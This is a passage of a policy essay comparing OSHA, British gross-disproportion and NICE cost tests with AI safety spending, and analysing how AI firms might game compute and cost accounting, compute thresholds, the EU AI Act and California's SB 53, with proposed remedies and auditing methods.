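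Critics say the British test is vague and encourages overspending. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* objects that no clear case law defines it and that *Edwards* was a claim for personal injury. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) blamed an "overly conservative" culture. The government cites as an example a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for public exposure from nuclear sites, when the average person in Britain receives 2.6 from all sources. The government planned to define gross disproportion in law for the nuclear industry by the end of 2026. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, expects the review's recommendation to matter well beyond that industry.

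HSE argues that a bias towards safety makes up for imprecise estimates, which do more damage when the risk is high. Most firms also never need to do the calculation, because they can follow established good practice. These are fair reasons for a multiple of two or three, but a multiple of ten is harder to justify where the estimates are good, since the same money might save several times as many lives elsewhere.

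### Should a firm's means matter?

The American and British regulators use different units, but neither lets an individual firm refuse a measure because it is short of money. If a common rule had to be affordable for every firm, the weakest firm would set the standard. Nineteen profitable firms could avoid a $2m precaution because the twentieth had earned only $1m. Giving each firm its own standard would be little better, because the poorest firms could spend less on safety and undercut careful rivals, and the people near their plants would have less protection.

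The opposing argument is that a rule ignoring company size can drive out small competitors. Suppose one company sells $9bn a year and twenty others sell $50m each. A measure costs every company $2m plus 0.1% of its annual sales.

| | Yearly sales | Cost | Share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| The large firm | $9bn | $11m | 0.12% |
| Each small firm | $50m | $2.05m | 4.1% |
| The whole industry | $10bn | $52m | 0.52% |

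The industry passes OSHA's 1% revenue test comfortably. But if the small firms have a 3% margin, each earns $1.5m, and the measure turns that into a loss of $0.55m. If they all close, the large firm has no competitors left. A regulator applying the Marshall test should notice this, because the test protects an industry's competitive structure as well as its existence, but one who looked only at the average would miss it. The EU's estimates for a company with one high-risk product also showed that a small firm can't be treated as a scaled-down large one.

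The better remedy is to cut the fixed cost rather than the protection, for example by letting firms share tests or giving small ones more time. Small firms also get some relief under the British test, which doesn't depend on their accounts. A workshop with five employees exposes fewer people than a factory with 500, so a precaution with the same fixed cost is more likely to be grossly disproportionate for the workshop. A small firm whose process could poison a whole town rightly gets no such relief. This makes the test fairer than an exemption based on size alone, which some AI laws use.

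### English health care: value first, then the total bill

Sujan, Habli and colleagues point out that British industry has a shared legal framework for deciding how much to spend on reducing risk, but health care has none. For new drugs, the English health service relies on NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year in full health, and a year in poor health counts as a fraction of one. For about two decades NICE usually recommended treatments that cost less than a threshold of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. In December 2025 the government announced that the threshold would rise to £25,000 to £35,000.

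Health officials use the cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) because money spent on one patient is not available for another. A common measure lets them compare a cancer drug with a hip operation. But the cost per QALY is the same whether ten people need a treatment or 100,000 do, so it can't show whether the health service has enough money to treat everyone.

Hepatitis C treatment showed the problem clearly. New drugs that cured most patients arrived in 2014 and 2015. A typical 12-week course of the best known, sofosbuvir, had a list price of about £35,000. If a cure gave the average patient two extra QALYs, a figure chosen for illustration, each QALY would cost £17,500, well within the range. But treating all of the roughly 160,000 people in England with the disease at once would have cost £5.6bn at list price, more than 5% of the health service's yearly budget.

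NICE approved the drugs, but the health service got extra time before it had to fund sofosbuvir. It then limited treatment to roughly 10,000 patients a year at first, giving priority to the sickest. At that rate it would have needed 16 years to treat everyone. Competition later brought prices down, and in 2019 the service agreed a deal with three manufacturers that aimed to eliminate the disease.

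The second unit became a formal test in 2017. If a treatment would cost more than £20m in any of its first three years, the health service would negotiate with the manufacturer and could ask to introduce the treatment more slowly. The threshold has since doubled.

The obvious complaint is that a patient's wait then depends on how many other people have the same illness. At £35,000 per patient, a drug for 500 people costs £17.5m and would not have faced the test, whereas an equally good drug for 160,000 people would have.

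The reply is that a very large bill does more harm elsewhere than the usual threshold implies. In the example, £5.6bn buys 320,000 QALYs for hepatitis patients. If the service otherwise spent £20,000 per QALY, it would give up 280,000, and immediate treatment would be worthwhile. But economists at the University of York estimated in 2015 that existing care produced a QALY for about £13,000. At that rate the service would give up about 430,000, more than the hepatitis patients would gain. The second test therefore concerns patients' health as well as the budget, though it justifies a delay or a lower price more readily than a refusal.

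### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Frontier AI has far fewer firms than any industry OSHA normally regulates. The silica rule covered more than 650,000 organisations, so the loss of a few weak ones hardly mattered. If five laboratories lead the field, losing one "marginal" firm removes a fifth of them, and the industry's average depends heavily on the finances of one or two firms.

Those accounts also change quickly. Based on the earlier estimates of Anthropic's revenue and second-quarter profit, the cost of its 2025 classifiers would have exceeded both of OSHA's screening thresholds, while the cost of their 2026 successor would exceed neither. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter, so the profit test would not have produced a meaningful result.

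An official who declared Anthropic's classifiers infeasible in early 2025 would have been wrong within a year, whereas OSHA took about three years to finalize its proposed silica rule. Older industries also find cheaper methods. Later reviews of the cotton rule found that the mills had spent much less than OSHA forecast, partly because new machinery both reduced dust and increased output. Still, few costs fall as quickly as the classifiers' did. The British duty is better suited to such changes, because firms must keep their precautions under review and new technology can make a higher standard reasonably practicable.

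The three systems also differ in whose harm they count. OSHA protects employees, who are a tiny share of the people an AI accident might hurt. NICE counts mainly the health of patients, but an AI company's model can also put people other than its customers at risk. British law is the closest match because it covers the public as well as employees, but it applies only to risks a firm can control. HSE says a railway needn't consider whether higher fares would push passengers onto more dangerous roads, although the government may. By the same reasoning, an AI company could leave out the harm done when its safeguards send users to a careless rival.

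The British calculation also needs a usable estimate of the risk. HSE accepts that estimates of how often an industrial accident will happen may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Estimates for an AI catastrophe are even less certain. If the yearly chance of the explosion in HSE's example could be anything from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, the most the firm might have to spend would range from £93,000 to £93m, and it could defend almost any decision in between. When a hazard is this uncertain and could seriously harm many people, HSE expects firms to adopt any precaution that looks reasonable at first sight, even if they can't show that its benefits justify its cost.

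## How firms can exploit the choice of unit

In these older systems, the regulator chooses the unit and sets the rules for counting. An AI company that reports the cost of a safety measure usually does both itself, and it often has a reason to prefer one answer. If it opposes a new rule, it wants the rule to look expensive. It may also want its voluntary safety work to look generous to the public and cheap to its investors, and its models to look small, because several laws apply only above a certain size.

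A firm can do all of this without stating anything false. Honest people also disagree about most of the choices involved, so an odd figure is weak evidence of bad faith. There is stronger evidence if a firm changes its definitions when its interests change. A company that describes a $100m project as safety research in its safety report and as product development in its pitch to investors is probably choosing the label to suit the reader.

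### Denominators, baselines and periods

The same safety research can be about 6% of a laboratory's R&D compute but 2% of its revenue, as in the estimates for Anthropic. A laboratory can therefore quote the larger share to look careful or the smaller one to reassure investors. The remedy is for laboratories to publish the amount spent along with their R&D compute, total compute and revenue, and to choose the headline denominator before they know the figures.

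Even a count of chips can mislead. A laboratory might have 100 old chips and 900 new ones that are each four times as fast. If it gives the old chips to its safety team, the team has 10% of the chips but only 2.7% of the computing power. Dean and Larsen therefore want laboratories to convert all their chips into a common measure and publish the conversion ratios.

A firm can also exploit the choice of baseline. Suppose it already spends $20m a year on security tests and a new law requires tests costing $30m. The law adds $10m, but a firm lobbying against it can quote the full $30m. Publishing the cost both with and without the measure prevents this. Anthropic's researchers measured their "40x" saving against the most expensive baseline available, but they also published the cost of the other designs, so anyone could work out the smaller figure. A baseline should also assume that the firm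 obeys the law and enforces its own rules. According to Reuters, Meta's revenue guardrail did not assume this.

A firm can also report only on a period when safety's share of compute was unusually high. Suppose a firm uses the same amount of R&D compute every month, and safety work takes 20% of it in the month before a launch and 3% in each of the other eleven. The average for the year is about 4.4%, so a report on the pre-launch month alone would make safety's share look more than four times as large. Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure every two weeks, which would stop firms from choosing which period to report. Any one two-week period may still be unusual, so each disclosure should also include a total for the past year.

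### Splitting, bundling and shared work

Suppose a regulator requires every safety measure that costs less than 1% of a firm's revenue, and three measures cost 0.6% each. A firm that wants to avoid them will present them as a single programme costing 1.8%, which is over the limit. A regulator can abuse the same rule by splitting a large programme into pieces that each pass, until the total is more than the firm can afford. The answer is to judge each measure by its own extra cost and benefit and then check the total separately, much as the English health service does with new drugs.

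A firm can also bundle a good measure with poor ones so that the whole package fails, as in the example of barriers at every railway crossing. Listing each measure's costs and benefits separately would expose this.

The cost of work with several purposes is harder to divide. Suppose a laboratory spends $100m on securing its data centres, and would have spent $70m anyway to protect its trade secrets. Only the other $30m is a cost of safety. A laboratory that attributed the full $100m to safety would more than triple the figure, and could use the inflated number to advertise how responsible it is or to complain about regulation.

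The usual rule charges safety only with the costs a firm would avoid if it dropped the safety aim. This rule counts the same cost twice when a project is worthwhile only because it serves two aims. If the $100m upgrade is worth $60m for safety and $60m for protecting secrets, the laboratory would cancel it if either reason disappeared, so the rule charges the full $100m to each. It is probably best to report such work on its own line. Anthropic instead counts it all as capability research, as do Dean and Larsen, but a company that assigned half of it to safety would not be cheating if it published that policy and followed it.

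### Work done in another model or company

A developer can understate the compute used to develop a model by counting part of it under another model. In distillation, the developer trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one, called the teacher, and the new model gains much of the teacher's ability for far less compute. If the teacher took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train and the new model took 2 × 10²⁵, the new model's own training accounts for less than a fifth of the combined 1.1 × 10²⁶.

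*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives a real example. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek produced its V3 model partly by distilling its more powerful R1, but the widely quoted $6m cost of V3 excludes the cost of training R1. DeepSeek stated in its technical report that the figure left out earlier research and experiments, so it was hardly being deceptive, but many people who repeated the figure omitted that qualification.

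Casper and colleagues propose seven principles for laws that use a model's cost or compute to decide whom to regulate. The most important principle is to count all the technical work that leads to the finished system, including data preparation, the training of a teacher model and discarded training runs. They exclude staff time and hardware purchases. They warn that guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, would let developers leave out the teacher model.

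Casper and colleagues' second principle exempts resources that anyone can get free, such as another company's open-weight model, because records of how they were made are often poor. Without a further condition, a developer could train a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, release it openly, train it with another 4 × 10²⁵ and report only the second amount. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators still count a developer's own open releases from roughly the previous six months. They also treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer. Two friendly companies with no formal agreement might still avoid the rule.

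The third principle protects safety work. Suppose a law applies above 10²⁶ operations, and a developer uses 9.8 × 10²⁵ to build a model and 0.4 × 10²⁵ to test it for dangerous abilities. If the tests count, the developer can escape the law by cancelling them. Casper and colleagues would therefore exclude from the count work done only to reduce risks to society, as long as it doesn't also make the model more capable. Their examples include removing child sexual abuse material from training data and teaching a model to refuse criminal requests.

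This exemption gives developers a reason to label other compute as safety work. A developer that used 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations could call a tenth of them safety work and report less than 10²⁶. Casper and colleagues would require a written justification that an auditor can check. O'Brien and colleagues' data filter took less than 1% as much compute as training one model, so a developer that wants to exclude 10% should have to explain how it used the rest.

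Under the other principles, developers may use reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable, but they must submit an itemised report that explains each estimate and exemption. Regulators should update the thresholds and counting rules regularly, and set separate thresholds for cost and compute so that crossing either one triggers regulation. Otherwise a developer could stay under a compute limit by paying people to write its training data, or under a cost limit by having machines generate it. Casper and colleagues accept that these principles mean more paperwork and some risk of leaking sensitive information.

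### Loopholes in compute thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must test it and report serious incidents. An American executive order of 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines how a developer could build a more capable model without exceeding either threshold.

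The order didn't make clear whether fine-tuning counted. Pistillo and Villalobos found that fine-tuning raised a language model's general performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it used 14.4% as much compute as the original training. They therefore proposed counting fine-tuning that used more than 15%. The table applies their rule to a model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train, with a threshold of 10²⁶.

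| Fine-tuning, in operations | Share of original training | Actual total | Total under the 15% rule | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × 10²⁵ | 1% | 9.1 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 13% | 1.02 × 10²⁶ | 9 × 10²⁵ | No, though the actual total is |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | 22% | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

The rule exempts a hospital that slightly adapts a large model, but it also exempts a developer that stays just below 15%. A developer could also double a model's compute by fine-tuning it ten times at 10% each, and would escape the rule unless the regulator added the rounds together. The 15% figure is also based on general performance, and Pistillo and Villalobos themselves note that fine-tuning can greatly improve narrow skills. In their examples, which include a model trained on mathematics, fine-tuning took less than 10% of the original compute. If the dangerous skill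 is a narrow one, such as hacking, 15% may be far too high.

By one estimate, reusing an existing model can cut training compute by a factor of up to about ten, so a regulator could treat a distilled model that took 2 × 10²⁵ operations as if it had taken up to 2 × 10²⁶. Enlarging a trained model instead of training a new one can save 20% to 76% of the compute. At a saving of 60%, a model that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations would have needed 1.25 × 10²⁶ from scratch.

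A developer can also move compute from training to use by letting the model work longer on each answer. By one estimate, using 100 to 1,000 times as much compute per answer can usually replace about 99% of the training compute. This turns a fixed cost into a running cost, which a threshold that counts only training compute leaves out.

Combining models raises the same problem. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes an experiment in which six open models, each trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, worked together and beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on a test of how well models follow instructions. The law firm thinks it is unclear how such a combination would count under existing thresholds.

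Firms have good commercial reasons to use most of these techniques, so using them doesn't show that a firm is trying to escape regulation. But a firm may also split a job purely to stay below a limit, which Seferis and Fist call "compute structuring" in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. They propose a way to detect it from information that cloud companies could realistically collect. A developer that trains on its own chips would be harder to catch, because no outside cloud company sees the work.

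### Avoision under the AI Act

Legal scholars use the word "avoision" for conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion, in which a firm obeys the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose. Yew and colleagues looked for ways to do this under the AI Act, whose fines of up to €35m or 7% of worldwide revenue give firms a strong reason to obey its wording. They sorted the methods by whether a firm escapes the Act altogether, claims an exemption or moves into a category with lighter duties.

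A firm might try to escape the Act by adding a human to its system and arguing that the result is no longer a machine with any autonomy. Suppose an employer uses AI to rank 10,000 job applicants a year, and pays someone €32 an hour to spend 15 seconds approving each result. The approvals would cost about €1,300 a year, compared with €29,277 for the five requirements in the 2021 study. They would give applicants very little protection, since people tend to accept a machine's advice. A regulator may well reject the firm's argument, because the Act covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy".

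Exemptions can invite similar behaviour. The Act exempts AI developed solely for scientific research. Yew and colleagues compare this with the research exemption in international whaling rules, under which Japan killed about 330 whales a year. They also give an example of a company seeking a category with lighter rules: Chrysler designed a small car for 2001 so that American environmental rules would class it as a light truck.

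These historical cases show that firms respond to categories in this way, but they aren't evidence that AI companies have done so. Yew and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that there was little documented avoision of the Act, because companies were still working out their response. The high-risk duties still haven't begun, so firms have had little reason to reveal how they will classify their systems. Regulators could prepare by asking each firm to record, before it knows what compliance would cost, why it put a system in a particular category.

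### California's two size tests

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) combines two units, the model and the firm. Anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a general model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500m in revenue in the previous calendar year (DLA Piper, 2025). Most of the law's duties apply only to large developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

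| Invented developer | Largest model, in operations | Last year's revenue | Status under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established laboratory | 3 × 10²⁶ | $20bn | Large frontier developer |
| Research subsidiary with no sales | 3 × 10²⁶ | $20bn, including its parent | Large frontier developer |
| New laboratory living on investors' money | 3 × 10²⁶ | $30m | Frontier developer |
| Fast-growing laboratory, with $4bn in sales this year | 3 × 10²⁶ | $400m | Frontier developer until next year |
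| Established laboratory with a distilled model | 8 × 10²⁵ | $20bn | Not covered |

Counting affiliates stops a rich company from qualifying as small by doing its research in a subsidiary that sells nothing. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* suggests that affiliates may include major investors. If so, the new laboratory in the table might also count as large, depending on who funds it.

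The law also closes the fine-tuning loophole more fully than the 15% proposal would. Secure Privacy's *California SB 53 Frontier AI Transparency Act Explained 2026*, a guide from a compliance company, states that the count includes the original training and any later fine-tuning. A model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train would therefore cross the threshold after another 1 × 10²⁵ operations of fine-tuning. The developer is harder to identify if one company does the original training and an unrelated company does the fine-tuning.

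The revenue test protects small firms but is a poor measure of danger. A new laboratory with $30m in sales and $5bn from investors can build the same model as an established rival. Casper and colleagues' idea of a separate cost threshold would help, because even a laboratory with little revenue has to spend a lot to train a very large model. If California also counted frontier developers as large if they spent over $500m on development, the new laboratory would have the same duties as its rival and most start-ups would still be exempt.

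Last year's revenue is easy to check, but it can be out of date in an industry where sales multiply within months. California's technology department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). But only the legislature can act on its advice, so a loophole could stay open for some time after the department finds it.

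### Auditing a share as small as the error

Calculating a safety share requires classifying thousands of separate jobs, whereas a size test needs only a few totals. Under Dean and Larsen's plan, a laboratory would log every job it runs, sort the jobs into categories with the help of AI, and have an outside auditor check the result. Dean and Larsen worry most about external compute, meaning work on chips outside the reported total, and about capability research labelled as something else. Both problems can arise without deliberate deception, because staff under pressure to meet a target tend to settle doubtful cases in the company's favour.

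Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method could withstand serious attempts to cheat. They estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, though they have little confidence in the details of their proposal. The effect of that margin on a safety share depends on whether it is six percentage points of all compute or 6% of the reported figure.

| Reported share of all compute | If the error is 6 percentage points | If the error is 6% of the figure |
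|---|---|---|
| Capability research, 64% | 58–70% | 60–68% |
| Capability research, 15% | 9–21% | 14–16% |
| Safety research, 6% | 0–12% | 5.6–6.4% |

The auditing is meant to verify a slowdown, and even the larger error, six points, would be tolerable for that. One version of the plan caps capability research at 15% of compute, and a laboratory whose true share was 21% would still have cut it by two-thirds from 64%. But with the same error, a laboratory that reported a 6% safety share could have used no compute on safety at all. A laboratory would have to report 11% to prove that it met a 5% minimum, so reporting a share like Anthropic's 6% of R&D compute would prove very little.

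Checking the safety category directly would work much better. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing descriptions of about 30 projects that aren't capability research, chosen at random, with larger projects more likely to be picked. If an auditor examined 30 projects chosen this way from the safety category and found them all genuine, the auditor could be 95% confident that no more than about 10% of the category's compute was mislabelled. A reported safety share of 6% would then mean a true share of at least about 5.4%, enough to show that the laboratory had met the minimum.

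That check doesn't detect chips left out of the reported total. Suppose a laboratory reports 100 units of compute and uses another 20 elsewhere for capability research. Its reported 6% safety share would really be 5%, a fairly small change, but a reported capability share of 15% would be 29%, nearly twice the cap. To catch this, an auditor needs purchase records, rental contracts and records of payments to other AI companies, as well as the laboratory's own logs.

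Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026, have now agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. By the same date, the six American companies must form internal safety teams and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have independent board committees review compliance by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

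None of these dated commitments covers the cost of safety work or the compute it uses. The auditors are to assess whether the safeguards work, which they could do without learning whether a safeguard costs 1% or 20%. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the audits or what makes an auditor independent, so two companies could meet the same commitment with very different levels of scrutiny. The criticism is fair, though Desai's firm sells such audits and would benefit from stricter rules. A company that can choose its auditor and the scope of the audit can leave out figures it doesn't want checked.
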